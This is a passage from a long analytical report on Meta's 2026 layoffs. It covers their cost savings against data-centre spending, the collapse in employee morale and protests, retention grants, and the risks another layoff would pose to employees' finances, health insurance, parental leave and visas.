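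Meta expects capital expenditure of $135–145 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. A saving of $3.2 billion is 2.3% of the midpoint of that range. In the third quarter, Meta spent $3.2 billion on data centres and equipment every eight or nine days.

This comparison makes the layoffs look less useful than they were, because Meta saves the cost of a job every year but buys a server once and uses it for several years. Accountants spread the server's price over its expected life. If a company pays $70,000 for a server and expects to use it for seven years, it records $10,000 a year in depreciation, which is the amount to compare with a yearly salary.

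If Meta's assets last seven years on average, spending of $140 billion creates depreciation of $20 billion a year, and savings from the layoffs equal 16% of that. Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings do, and the percentage changes with the average life assumed. It would be 11% for five years and 23% for ten.

A third comparison needs no assumption about how long assets last. Meta's depreciation ran at an annual rate of $25.4 billion in the second quarter, $8.1 billion more than a year earlier.

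| Full cost per job | Yearly saving | Share of 2026 capital expenditure | Share of the yearly depreciation it creates | Share of the past year's rise in depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $3.2 billion | 2.3% | 16% | 40% |
| $600,000 | $4.8 billion | 3.4% | 24% | 60% |

The layoffs could thus offset a good part of the increase already recorded in Meta's accounts. One human-resources executive projected a larger cut of 19,500 people or more, which at $400,000 each would have saved at least $7.8 billion, nearly all of the increase. No published document shows that Meta chose the number of layoffs to offset the increase.

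If Meta keeps spending at this rate, the saving from the layoffs will offset a shrinking share of its new depreciation. Each year's purchases add $20 billion to yearly depreciation, while the saving stays at $3.2 billion. After two years, the saving covers 8% of the new depreciation. After seven, when the first year's equipment is fully written off, yearly depreciation reaches $140 billion and the share falls to 2.3%. Depreciation starts only when an asset enters service, so much of what Meta spent in 2026 will not affect its profits until 2027 or later.

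The layoffs saved Meta very little in 2026. The first employees left the payroll in late July, so savings for the rest of the year come to about $1.4 billion, and $1.2 billion in severance offsets most of that. Most of the net savings come from 2027 onwards.

### Other ways to pay for data centres

Meta had much larger sources of cash than payroll cuts. It spent $22.9 billion on share buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. That pause freed about seven times as much cash as the layoffs save in a year. Meta also raised $24.9 billion by borrowing in the second quarter. At the end of June it held $90 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover the cost of employing the 8,000 laid-off workers for another 28 years.

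Meta could also have cut products. Reality Labs lost $8.6 billion in six months, and Gerut reports that Meta said in October it would move some of the division's investment into AI. Meta also plans to issue non-voting shares in January 2027 to support investment, acquisitions and employee pay, according to Xinhua.

The layoffs probably save Meta less cash than they cut from its reported expenses, because shares given to employees count as an expense but use little cash directly. Laying off an engineer who receives half her pay in shares therefore frees less cash for chips than her full cost in the accounts.

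### What management told investors

In April, Li, the chief financial officer, told investors that Meta's operating income would be higher in 2026 than in 2025, and she repeated this in July. This commitment helps explain why even a modest saving mattered. Depreciation on data centres reduces operating income once they come into use, so Meta had to earn more or save elsewhere to meet the target. Meta could fund the buildings by issuing shares or borrowing, but neither would increase operating income.

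On the same day in April, Meta raised both ends of its range for 2026 capital expenditure by $10 billion, to $125–145 billion. It said the main reason was higher component prices. The $10 billion increase was three times the yearly saving from cutting 8,000 jobs. Meta left its forecast for total expenses unchanged at $162–169 billion.

The August settlement made the target hard to reach. Meta's operating income was $83.3 billion in 2025 and $54.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it needed at least $28.7 billion in the last quarter, more than double what it earned in the third. Without the settlement charge, it would have needed less than $19 billion, which looks achievable.

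Investors were less worried about staff costs than about what the AI spending would bring in. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, wrote in a note quoted by Gerut that investors still wanted clarity on how the spending would turn into returns for shareholders. After the July results, which included a 91% fall in free cash flow, Meta's shares dropped 4.2% in after-hours trading, Fortune (2026) reported. In October free cash flow was worse, but the shares rose by as much as 7%. Revenue had beaten expectations, and capital expenditure was $35 billion, below the $41 billion investors had expected.

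That relief may be brief. Meta had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend another $49 billion by December to reach the bottom of its range. It has given no spending range for 2027. In October it was still preparing that year's budget and said it would keep investing heavily in AI and its established business, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

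### Did agents make the staff unnecessary?

Project OT is the best evidence that they did, or that Meta's leaders thought they soon would. By May, however, Meta's own data suggested that the agents were falling short.

The October results support the claim less than they seem to. Revenue per employee was $967,000 in the third quarter, 48% more than a year earlier. It would have risen 26% even if the number of employees had not changed, because Meta showed 10% more advertisements at prices 14% higher. The rest of the increase comes from dividing revenue by a smaller workforce. Most of the people laid off had also been gone for little more than two months, too short a time for their absence to hurt sales.

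In October, Li gave investors an example of AI reducing computing costs rather than staff costs. She said that Meta's Muse models could analyse content at less than a fifth of the processing cost of its earlier systems. EconoTimes notes that this figure came from offline tests, and that Meta did not say whether it had made such savings in live use.

### Did the cuts help to pay for data centres?

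Meta gave this explanation in its memo, and few companies would volunteer one so unpopular if it were false. Li's commitment on operating income gave management a motive. The 40% figure also gives the claim limited support, since the layoffs could offset a substantial part of one year's rise in depreciation.

The savings from the layoffs could not fund the construction, and Meta did not need them to. It had $90 billion available and was raising share-based pay by more than the layoffs would save. It also kept the 7,000 people it moved to AI teams, who would cost $2.8 billion a year at $400,000 each. A company looking only for savings would have laid off many of them too.

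The cancellation of the second wave is further evidence that money was not the main motive. Zuckerberg halted the planning in May, just after Meta had raised its capital expenditure forecast. Free cash flow then fell almost to zero and then turned negative, yet Meta announced no new company-wide cut. If the main purpose had been to pay for data centres, the case for a November layoff would have grown stronger over the summer. Zuckerberg may still have accepted that case but decided that the damage to morale was too great.

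### Was Meta overstaffed?

Meta had repeatedly cut jobs and then hired again. Fortune (2024) reported that in autumn 2024, after two years of layoffs in the name of efficiency, the company had more than 72,000 employees, 9% more than a year before. Over the next twelve months the number rose another 8%, despite the cuts of February 2025. On one view, the May layoffs were another correction after too much hiring, and AI was a better explanation for Zuckerberg to give investors than a repeated mistake.

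Meta's financial results cast doubt on the explanation that its hiring had got out of control. Revenue grew 22% in 2025, much faster than the workforce, and the company's operating margin was 41% just before the layoffs. These figures don't prove that every team was busy, since a very profitable company can afford to employ people it doesn't need.

The idea that AI was only an excuse is even weaker. Meta's executives evidently believed in the agents, though they may have been wrong about them. An excuse is meant for outsiders, and Meta kept Project OT secret. Reorganizing teams around agents was also a lot of trouble to take for a public-relations story.

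### What the accounts can settle

Meta's accounts show that the layoffs did not finance its data centres, though the savings may have softened the effect on profits. The accounts are much less useful for determining whether Meta could cut staff because AI agents were capable or because it had been overstaffed. In either case, a company could lose 15% of its employees while its revenue kept growing. Both explanations could be true, in different teams.

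All three factors most likely contributed. Executives considered cuts as deep as 60% in some teams because of what they expected agents to do, they wanted savings in 2026 because profits were under pressure, and two years of hiring had left them with more positions to remove. How much each factor contributed to the 8,000 layoffs is unknown.

Meta's hiring in 2027 should give better evidence of whether AI agents took over the work of the staff it cut. If Meta refills those positions, the agents probably hadn't. If the workforce stays near 67,000, comparing teams that use agents heavily with teams that don't would help explain why. If Meta had been overstaffed, both groups should manage with fewer people, whereas capable agents would help mainly the teams that use them.

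## How fear spread and how management responded

Meta's employees read about the layoffs in the press before the company told them anything. On 13 March 2026, almost ten weeks before the first wave, Paul, Horwitz and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Meta was planning to cut 20% or more of its workforce. Meta had nearly 79,000 employees, so a 20% cut would affect about 15,800 people. Their three sources said Meta had not settled the date or final size of the cuts. Two of them said top executives had already told other senior leaders to start planning.

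Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called this "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches" but did not deny that Meta was planning layoffs. Zuckerberg and his executives had drawn up Project OT in January, so the plan was theoretical only in that they had not yet fixed the numbers.

Meta's leaders mostly avoided discussing the report with ordinary staff, according to TechSpot. They told senior managers to say that jobs would "evolve" because of AI. An employee given that answer could not tell from it whether Meta planned to change her duties or eliminate her position.

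In April, Reuters reported that Meta would cut 10% of its staff on 20 May and make further cuts later in the year, as Politis recounts. That month, Meta told its staff about the May layoffs but not about the November wave it was planning. Employees who remembered the March report could work out that if Meta wanted to cut at least 20% of its staff and was starting with 10%, at least another 8,000 people would lose their jobs.

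The layoffs began with an email sent at 4 a.m. in Singapore and then moved west, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Layoffs Leave Employees Wary Despite Zuckerberg’s Reassurance*. It was then 1 p.m. on 19 May in California, so employees there could hear from colleagues in Asia that the cuts had started and still have to wait overnight to learn whether they had lost their own jobs.

### Why people who kept their jobs were afraid

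Meta laid off about 8,000 people in May and kept about 70,000, and nearly all of them had spent the same ten weeks wondering whether they would lose their jobs. They had reason to update their résumés, put off large purchases and ask colleagues what they had heard. Those who remained on 21 May still had reason to do these things if another round was coming.

A partial denial can make the wait for news of layoffs worse. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance that her company is planning layoffs. She expects a company with a plan to answer evasively 90% of the time, and a company without one to do so 20% of the time and otherwise deny the report. If her company answers evasively, she should raise her estimate to 82%. The 20% may be too low, because many companies refuse to discuss staffing whatever their plans are. If companies without a plan are evasive half the time, her estimate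 should be 64%, still above her original 50%.

Meta's announcement in April made the press more credible to staff than the company, because it confirmed a large part of a report that Meta had dismissed as speculative only weeks earlier. Staff therefore had good reason to believe the same news agency when it wrote that more cuts would follow, and executives were in fact planning the November wave at the time.

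One engineer's experience shows how far the fear could exceed the risk. The engineer, who worked on the systems that run Meta's AI, told Orosz they had put their chance of losing their job in May at 50%, according to an issue of *The Pulse* on resignations at Meta. The company-wide rate was 10%, and the chance of any unwanted change, including the 7,000 reassignments, was only about 20%. The engineer may have had personal reasons for a higher estimate, but someone who did not know how Meta was choosing whom to lay off had little basis for a better one. The engineer started looking for other work a few weeks before 20 May and kept the job, but remained worried about another round of layoffs in early 2027.

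Britain's consultation rules also frightened some employees who kept their jobs. Meta told some staff there that they were at risk, then withdrew the notices a few weeks later for what Orosz calls "a good chunk" of them, though he gives no number. These employees had already started job-hunting, and the experience probably left many of them expecting to be named in the next round too.

Repeated rounds of layoffs also affect how colleagues treat each other. *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an X post by Jeremy Bernier, a senior software engineer whom Meta had laid off. He asked readers to imagine a team in which one member would "get axed" every six months, and wrote that of course it would become toxic. Bernier had just lost his job and may have been describing the company at its worst, but ranking people against their teammates does give them a reason not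 to help each other.

### Protests and a union drive

Employees had been complaining on internal platforms for months before the layoffs. In April, Meta announced a programme that recorded their computers, which gave them something specific to complain about. When staff asked what kind of privacy review the programme had gone through, Bosworth answered "the usual kind?", according to Platformer. One employee later posted a meme on an internal forum that read "0 days since our last nonsense", The Straits Times reported.

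In May, about a week before the layoffs, employees took their protest into the offices, leaving flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on top of toilet paper dispensers (Paul, 2026). The flyers carried the question "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" and pointed readers to the petition against the recordings. Paul called this the most visible sign so far of a "nascent labor movement" at the company.

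American law protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, even if they have no union, but it does not protect managers in the same way. An employer can still lay off a petitioner for an unrelated reason, and an employee who did not know how Meta chose whom to lay off would find it hard to prove that the petition played a part. More than 1,600 people signed despite these risks, which is more impressive than their share of the workforce suggests.

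A group of British employees began recruiting for United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union. Paul's *Meta employees protest mouse tracking software amid growing unrest* (2026) reports that their website's address alluded to the best-selling book by Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer. Eleanor Payne, an organizer with the union, said that staff were "paying the price for management's reckless and expensive bets". A union organizer can be expected to say this during a membership drive, but staff with no connection to the union also commonly complained about being made to train their replacements.

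A recognized union would have helped British staff, because an employer planning mass redundancies in Britain must consult the recognized union if there is one. Otherwise it must consult representatives elected by the employees, often in a hurry and without experience. But the campaign was still recruiting members, the first step towards recognition, when Paul described it. Even a recognized union could not have prevented the May layoffs, because the employer has to consult but still makes the decision.

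### How far morale fell

The best measurement comes from the Pulse survey that Meta gives its employees every six months. Favourable sentiment fell from 74% to 55%, according to Politis and TechSpot, which both summarize Reuters. If the answers represented all 78,000 employees, about 15,000 fewer people felt favourable. Chance cannot explain a drop of that size, because random variation would rarely move the result by more than about four points even if only 1,000 people had answered each time.

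The published figures omit the questions, response rates and survey dates, so it is hard to tell exactly what had fallen. The Pulse survey covers several subjects. Varnham O'Regan and Toonkel's *Does Facebook Make the World Better?*, published shortly after Facebook renamed itself Meta, reported that 50% of employees in an earlier edition said they believed the company made the world better. That figure isn't comparable with the 55% from 2026, because employees could doubt that the company made the world better and still like their jobs.

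"Favourable sentiment" also does not measure job insecurity. An employee might answer unfavourably because she feared a layoff, hated labelling data, resented the recordings or missed colleagues who had gone. The survey probably understates the discontent. Some of the unhappiest people had left or were about to, and others may not have trusted their employer with an honest answer while it was choosing whom to lay off.

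Myle writes in *Meta Exec Admits Employees Feel Crushed by Zuckerberg's Leadership* that Meta's culture scores had dropped 39% from a peak in 2024. The figure probably comes from the ratings that employees leave on Blind. It is a relative change, so it should be compared with the Pulse survey's 26% fall, from 74 to 55, rather than with the 19-point difference. On a five-point scale, a 39% drop would take a company from 4.0 to about 2.4.

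In April, after Meta announced the layoffs, users on the forum Blind called the company "dead and depressing" and described ten-hour days that ran into weekends, according to Gadget Review. "We're being deleted like numbers to boost stock," one wrote. Posts like these are good evidence of what some employees felt, but not of how many felt it. Unhappy employees have more reason to post than contented ones, former employees may keep their accounts, and a few angry people can write many posts. The posts also help spread fear, because worried employees who check the forum for news will mostly find other worried employees.

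Morale almost certainly fell a long way. The company's own survey and an outside forum both recorded a steep decline, even though they are likely to err in opposite directions. On 2 June, Bosworth told "Tuesdays with Boz", a weekly staff session, that "the vibes are off" and that morale was probably among the worst it had ever been. Weisberger took the remarks from a leaked recording of the call. This was only Bosworth's impression, but he had worked at the company for 20 years and had no motive to make his own reorganization look worse than it was.

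### What Zuckerberg promised

On 20 May, the day of the layoffs, Zuckerberg told the remaining employees in a memo that "success isn't a given" in AI. In 2022 he had said of Meta's first mass layoff, "I got this wrong." Quiroz-Gutierrez found the new memo detached. The Star-Telegram took nearly the opposite view, because Zuckerberg also wrote that it was sad to say goodbye to people and that he felt "the weight of that".

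Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a post to employees that Meta did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year." Employees immediately noticed that this wording left room for more layoffs. Their comments on the post quoted the words "company-wide" and "expect", and one person wrote, "Things sometimes go 'unexpectedly'", according to Reuters' *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs* (2026).

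They were reading it correctly. "Expect" made the sentence a forecast, and Zuckerberg could have believed it when he wrote it and still changed his mind in September. "Company-wide layoffs" did not cover cuts in one team or country, however large, or dismissals for poor performance, which Project OT had treated as a way to shrink teams. "This year" had only seven months left, so the memo gave no assurance about January 2027.

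Zuckerberg's caution was defensible, because no chief executive can honestly guarantee jobs in a business that is changing quickly, and breaking a firm promise would have done more damage than never making one. But he could have told staff that Meta had been planning another round of layoffs in November and that he had halted the planning the night before. That would have answered the April report directly and shown staff what had changed. It would also have meant admitting that the report was right, on the day that thousands of people were losing their jobs. He admitted only that Meta had not communicated as clearly as it aspired to.

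Three weeks later Zuckerberg wrote to employees again. By then the anger in Applied AI had become public within the company, where someone had interrupted a livestreamed staff meeting with an expletive-filled outburst, according to Kanchwala's *'Most People Find The Work Soul-Crushing'*. Reuters' *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift* (2026) reported on 12 June that his memo said Meta had made mistakes in reshaping its workforce and would "almost certainly make more".

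Zuckerberg repeated that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026 and said he wanted to give staff more stability. Some coverage made this sound firmer than it was. Small (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta ‘Made Mistakes’*, wrote that Zuckerberg had "promised" no more that year, and Gupta (2026) used the headline *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026, admits mistakes*. But Gupta also reported that Zuckerberg did not want to "over promise", because Meta could not control how the world was changing.

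He also wrote in the June memo that creating new roles allowed Meta to "shrink the size of teams" because it could transfer some people back if it had cut too deep. This was prudent for management, since a company can return an engineer from Applied AI to her old team but has to hire a replacement if it lays her off by mistake. It was less comfortable for the reassigned engineers, who were now a reserve for teams that might not need them. The memo did not say what would happen to people whose old teams managed without them. Zuckerberg said management was focused on finding new roles for them.

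He told a staff meeting in July that Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet", according to the Reuters account that Marneedi quotes. This frank admission could reassure a worried employee, because if the agents were falling short, Meta had less reason to cut more jobs for the moment. But he also forecast better results within three to six months, and an employee who believed that forecast could expect the argument for smaller teams to return at about the time his assurance ran out.

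### Perks, managers and publicity

Management also tried to make the jobs more pleasant. It raised the budgets for snacks, travel, team offsites and corporate events, and planned a large hackathon for July, where employees from different teams would build things with Meta's latest models. Weisberger mocked the snacks by comparing them to the melon parties in *Severance*, a television series about a sinister office. The events may have helped, since thousands of people had just joined teams of strangers. But the perks would not reassure employees who feared losing their salaries in January, and they cost very little compared with what the layoffs saved.

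Changes to management were closer to what staff had complained about. IBTimes UK's *'The Vibes Are Off'* reports that Meta promised to limit managers to about 20 direct reports, move people between teams less often and offer optional coaching in AI. The limit conflicted with the pod structure, in which a unit head oversaw 30 to 50 people. A manager with 20 reports is more likely to know enough about their work to defend them when the company next ranks its staff, though 20 is still a lot.

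Meta's most useful concessions gave employees back some choice. The company let people who had been pushed into Applied AI apply for jobs elsewhere in the company, and it first softened and then suspended the recording programme. These changes responded to staff requests but didn't make anyone's job safer, except perhaps for engineers who returned to a team that badly needed them.

Over the summer Meta also made its case to the public, with an advertisement about "betting on people" and a long essay by Zuckerberg on the future of AI. According to Politis, both presented Meta as wanting to give workers more power instead of automating their jobs. Then, on 26 August, Reuters made Project OT public. Meta could still defend the slogan, because it had kept most of its staff and was paying some of them more than ever. For the others, the advertisement probably confirmed that Meta's public statements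 didn't match its private plans.

### Resignations and retention grants

Some of the engineers Meta most wanted to keep were leaving. According to Orosz, they went mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI, and smaller AI companies were also hiring people who knew how to run very large computer systems. Long-serving engineers told him that Meta used to let people leave without a counteroffer. In the summer, it began offering large stock grants to some who resigned.

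The grants ranged from $400,000 to more than $1 million and vested over about three years. Orosz spoke to seven staff and principal engineers, who rank above senior engineers at Meta (levels IC6 and IC7). The grants of more than $1 million went to engineers with offers from Anthropic or OpenAI, while two with offers from smaller start-ups got $400,000 and $600,000. None of the seven knew of a mid-level or senior engineer who had received a grant. Seven accounts are too few to show how common the grants were, but enough to show that Meta had changed its practice.

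Meta's grants often failed to keep engineers. Three engineers with offers from Anthropic handed in their resignations. Two refused Meta's grant, and the third accepted it but left a month later without the shares. Another engineer, whom Meta had moved to AI training against their wishes, had been ready to join Google for less pay. When Meta offered a grant to stay, the engineer showed the figure to Google, which raised its offer and hired them.

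Fear of layoffs makes this kind of grant less attractive. Suppose an engineer receives $600,000 in shares that vest in three equal yearly instalments, and loses the unvested shares if Meta lays her off. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a layoff before each instalment, the grant is worth about $488,000 to her on average, ignoring changes in the share price. If she puts the chance at 50%, like the engineer who tried to guess the odds in May, it is worth $175,000. Meta could have made the same grant worth more to employees by promising to pay out the shares in full if it ended their jobs.

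The remaining staff also learned from the grants that saying they were resigning could get them shares. Two of the people Orosz asked had done this, and their director and the human-resources department offered them shares without needing to see an outside offer. An equally good engineer who said nothing got no shares, and an ordinary engineer who tried the same thing might have lost her job.

Some employees left for reasons other than fear, including pay. Meta granted many employees shares in March 2022 and March 2023, when the share price was around $200. By the time Orosz wrote, the price was about $540. Someone with a four-year grant worth $100,000 a year at the 2022 price was now receiving shares worth $270,000 a year. When that grant ran out, a new one of $100,000 a year would mean a pay cut of $170,000. Some engineers were waiting for the grants due around January before deciding whether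 to leave. For them, the end of 2026 mattered as much because of the money as because of Zuckerberg's assurance.

Meta's headcount is consistent with a wave of resignations but does not prove one. At least 3,200 people, about 4% of the workforce, left between March and September for reasons other than the May layoffs and were not replaced. Ordinary turnover could cause a drop of that size in six months at a company that had closed its vacancies. Orosz is also not a neutral observer, since he ends his account by urging other companies to recruit from Meta. His evidence is strongest on who was leaving and why, and he found that experienced people with good offers were leaving.

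The engineer who had put the odds at 50% turned down offers from Google and a start-up after getting a supportive new manager, then resigned a month later when the start-up offered more shares. In notes for Orosz, the engineer described a "doom loop" for those who stayed, in which low morale leaves a company full of well-paid, unmotivated people who get little done. Such a company has more reason to lay people off. Orosz thinks few had much reason to stay except the money or a work visa. Employees who depended on a visa, or who could not expect an offer from Anthropic, had the same worries about 2027 but were far less able to act on them.

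## The risk and cost of another job loss

How well founded Meta employees' fear was depends on how likely another layoff was and how much it would have harmed those who lost their jobs. A small chance of losing a visa can justify more worry than a large chance of spending a few weeks between jobs.

### The chance over two years

Meta announced four company-wide layoffs between November 2022 and April 2026, of about 13%, 13%, 5% and 10% of its workforce. An employee with average odds each time had a 65% chance of keeping her job through all four. Spread over four years, her risk of being laid off was about 10% a year. Counting only from the start of 2024, a year without a company-wide cut, the average risk was about 5% a year.

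Someone who wants a child has to consider the risk of losing their job over more than one year, because trying to conceive, pregnancy and leave can easily take two. If 10% of staff lose their jobs each year, an employee has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of keeping their job for two years and a 19% chance of losing it. At 5% a year, the chance of losing it is about 10%.

Actual risk depended heavily on timing, because Meta cuts jobs in large rounds. In the two years from November 2022, two rounds made the combined risk 24%. The two years from June 2023 included only the 5% cut, and the risk over the two years from June 2024 was about 15%. Employees could not have known in advance which period they were in.

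Zuckerberg's assurance about 2026 did little to reduce the layoff risk for someone planning a family in August 2026. Three of Meta's four layoff rounds became public between January and April, and the following two years include those months in both 2027 and 2028.

### Differences between employees

An average risk of 10% a year could mean that half the staff face a 2% risk and the other half 18%. Over two years, those risks would be 4% and 33%.

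Managers were probably in the riskier half. Meta's official layoff notices for its main offices in California and around Seattle listed the jobs of 4,665 people cut in May, according to 千龙网's *Meta 裁员 8000 人，开发岗、管理岗成“重灾区”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. More than 1,400 were managers, nearly half of them in software engineering. Almost 1,000 were software engineers who managed nobody, 419 were data scientists and 301 were product managers. Marketing lost fewer than 100 people and sales fewer than 50.

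These counts can't be converted into layoff rates because Meta has not published how many people it employed in each role. Managers made up 30% of the cuts, so if they were 15% of the staff in those offices, their risk was twice the average. Engineers who didn't manage a team made up 21% of the cuts. If they were a third of the staff, their risk was about two thirds of the average. Meta also moved thousands of engineers to AI training, which may have spared some of them a layoff.

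A good rating seems to have given limited protection. Lulala Chen, a Taiwanese engineer with six years at Meta, described surviving about six rounds of layoffs in *挺過6波裁員還是有壓力！AI席捲矽谷 科技巨頭員工的生存焦慮*, an October report by the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS. Chen said that the colleagues who lost their jobs had not performed worse than others and that nobody knew why Meta had picked them. This is an impression, since engineers rarely see colleagues' ratings, but it fits Meta's own account, in which past ratings were one of seven criteria.

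Surviving many rounds of layoffs is weak evidence that an employee's job is safe. If six rounds each cut 10% of staff at random, 53% of people would survive all of them.

Chen also said that engineers working on products with no direct link to AI wondered whether Meta still considered those products important enough to keep. That worry was reasonable, since Meta was moving people and money into AI, but AI jobs were not safe either. Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI unit in October 2025. Layoff Alert's *Meta Platforms, Inc. (1 Meta Way) Layoffs*, a page that collects official layoff notices, lists 261 cuts at Meta's headquarters that took effect on or around 22 December 2025. These were probably part of the 600, since they took effect about 60 days after the October announcement. Cuts to a single unit like this one would raise the yearly risk of job loss by just under one percentage point,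 and an assurance about company-wide layoffs would not cover them.

### Why past rates may mislead

Meta's layoff record does not include the second wave it cancelled. If the agents' weak results led Meta to cancel it, as Stan reports, thousands of employees kept their jobs in November 2026 because the software was not good enough that May. Past layoff rates do not indicate how good the software will be in 2027.

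The projected cut of 25% or more gives some idea of what a revived plan might involve. A 25% cut would have reduced Meta's workforce from about 78,000 to 58,500. Layoffs and other departures had brought it down to 66,775 by the end of September, so Meta would need to lose about 8,300 more people, or 12%, to reach 58,500. Some of them would leave without being laid off.

| Assumption | First year | Second year | Chance of losing the job within two years |
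|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate since the start of 2024 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Average rate since November 2022 | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Meta shrinks to 58,500 through layoffs, then repeats the 2026 cut | 12% | 10% | 21% |
| Average rate since November 2022, doubled in a year of parental leave | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| Meta cuts a quarter of its staff, then repeats the 2026 cut | 25% | 10% | 33% |

The doubled rate for parental leave is a guess at the size of the effect that employees suing Meta allege. They have not proved that leave raised the risk at all. The last line assumes that agents improve enough for Meta to try again from its current size.

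A reasonable estimate of an average employee's risk of losing their job is 10% to 20% over two years. Most people could therefore expect to keep their jobs, but a 20% risk is high enough to affect a decision that depends on two years of steady income and insurance.

### September to December 2026

The November date for the second wave had passed by early December, and news outlets had reported no new company-wide layoff at Meta, so Zuckerberg's forecast had been correct so far.

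Meta's French subsidiary, however, was finalizing an agreement under which about 100 of its 300 employees would leave, La Lettre's *Meta France lance un plan de départs* (2026) reported on 4 November. *Meta France* (Thobel, 2026) places the jobs in Paris, and *Meta supprime un tiers de ses effectifs en France* (Ficca, 2026) gives 100 as the maximum.

The departures in France are voluntary because Meta is using a *rupture conventionnelle collective*, a collective agreement that sets the terms on which employees may choose to leave. It counts as neither a dismissal nor a resignation, and the employer does not have to give an economic reason for it, according to Entreprendre Service Public's *Collective conventional rupture*, a French government guide. The agreement must also rule out using dismissals to reach its target if too few people volunteer. The headline of Erculisse (2026), *Meta licencie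 un tiers de ses emplois en France*, is therefore misleading, because *licencie* means "lays off".

The terms look generous. In *Meta also invites employees to resign*, Williams (2026) reports a payment of 2.15 months' salary for each year of service, up to ten months of "mobility leave" at 80% of gross salary, and money for retraining or starting a business. Someone with six years at Meta would get almost 13 months' salary, plus the equivalent of up to eight more during the leave. Meta collected preliminary applications until 5 November, and the French authorities still had to approve the agreement. Williams writes for a minor news site, so these details are less certain than the number of jobs.

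A voluntary plan for about 100 people in one country, or 0.15% of Meta's workforce, does not break an assurance about company-wide layoffs, but it does show how little that assurance meant to staff in a small office. Williams adds that 88 people left the French business in an earlier round in 2024, when it had 358 employees. If 100 more leave, it will have shrunk by 44% in under three years. La Lettre connects the plan to the global 10% cut that Meta announced in April, so it may be a late part of the first wave, which took longer in France because Meta had to negotiate with employee representatives.

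Nobody had published a plan for layoffs in 2027, but some employees expected them. An AI infrastructure engineer wrote to Orosz that "surely Zuck will do another round in 2027" because the company still had too many people. The engineer was guessing, but the timing is plausible, since Zuckerberg's assurance ends in December and Meta was still preparing its 2027 budget in the autumn.

### What a layoff would cost

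Unvested equity is often the largest sum a laid-off employee loses, but its value on paper overstates the loss. For example, an engineer with a $200,000 salary, $150,000 a year in shares and three years of shares still to vest would forfeit $450,000 in shares if she were laid off. But she would have had to work three more years to receive them, and a new employer would probably grant her shares of its own. Her loss is what she would have earned at Meta minus what she earns elsewhere, counting any months without pay.

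The gap was widest for people with shares granted in March 2022 and March 2023, when the price was low, because few employers would match what those shares had become worth. But four-year grants from those dates will have largely vested by March 2027, so a layoff after that would cost these employees less than one in 2025. New grants could make a layoff more costly again. One engineer wanted to start his own company, but management persuaded him to stay until the end of the year by hinting at a January grant that could exceed $1 million. If Meta laid him off before any of those shares vested, he would have delayed his company without receiving any of them.

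Losing health insurance matters more during a pregnancy. An employee who is laid off can stay on Meta's plan by paying the full premium, and she can usually join her partner's plan or buy one on the public insurance marketplace, where insurers cannot refuse her or charge her more because she is pregnant. Changing plans mid-year can still be expensive. Many plans have a deductible, an amount the patient pays each year before the insurer covers most costs. If she had already paid a $3,000 deductible by July, a new plan could require her to pay another before the birth, and it might not cover her doctor.

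She would also lose protected leave. The federal Family and Medical Leave Act applies only after 12 months with the same employer. If Meta laid her off in the third month of pregnancy and she started a new job in the fifth, she would have worked there for about four months when the baby arrived. Her new employer could offer leave anyway, and California protects time off for a disability caused by pregnancy, however long the employee has worked there. Elsewhere, she might have to negotiate for leave. Almost anyone who changes jobs while pregnant faces this loss, including those who leave by choice, and it is a good reason to delay either the job change or the pregnancy.

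Workers on an H-1B visa, which ties a skilled foreign worker to a sponsoring employer, have less time than their colleagues to find a new job. A new employer usually has to file a petition within 60 days after the old job ends, or before the worker's permitted stay expires if that is sooner. Before filing, the employer needs a statement about wages and working conditions, which the Department of Labor takes about seven working days to certify. If preparing the papers takes another week, the worker needs an offer by about day 40.

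Meta's 63 days of notice helped visa holders, who had 123 days in all to find a new job if they started looking at once. That is enough for a well-known engineer but may not be for someone in a specialized role with few openings. A worker who runs out of time may have to leave the country with a partner and children whose visas depend on the job.

A second income can make the months without pay bearable. Chen and Chen's partner both work in technology and have children in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Chen said the family could manage on two incomes but would be under much more pressure on one. A couple with two jobs is also more likely to face at least one layoff. If each partner has a 19% risk over two years and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses a job is 34%, but the chance that both do is under 4%. Technology companies often cut jobs at the same time, so the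 risk of losing both incomes is probably higher.

### The market for another job

The engineers whom Anthropic and OpenAI were hiring could have quickly replaced a job at Meta. Orosz quotes Ryan Nystrom, a former Meta engineer at the software company Notion, who told his old colleagues that "the handcuffs are an illusion". That may be true for a staff engineer with experience of very large systems.

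But Orosz found these people because they were resigning, and most already had a job offer. His account includes little about people who looked for a job and did not get one. It also covers mainly senior engineers, while managers were the largest group in the May layoff notices. If other companies are also removing layers of management, a laid-off manager may take a long time to find another job.

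A November report on the wider market was more discouraging. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes findings by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers estimated that if white-collar jobs had followed their 2005 to 2019 growth trend, there would have been about 33.4 million in 2026. There were about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5%. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

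According to the researchers, the missing workers were people employers had never hired, not people who had lost jobs. When employers lay off few people and hire few, a typical worker is fairly safe, but one who does lose her job has fewer openings to apply for. Meta's employees faced both repeated layoffs at their own company and slow hiring at many others.

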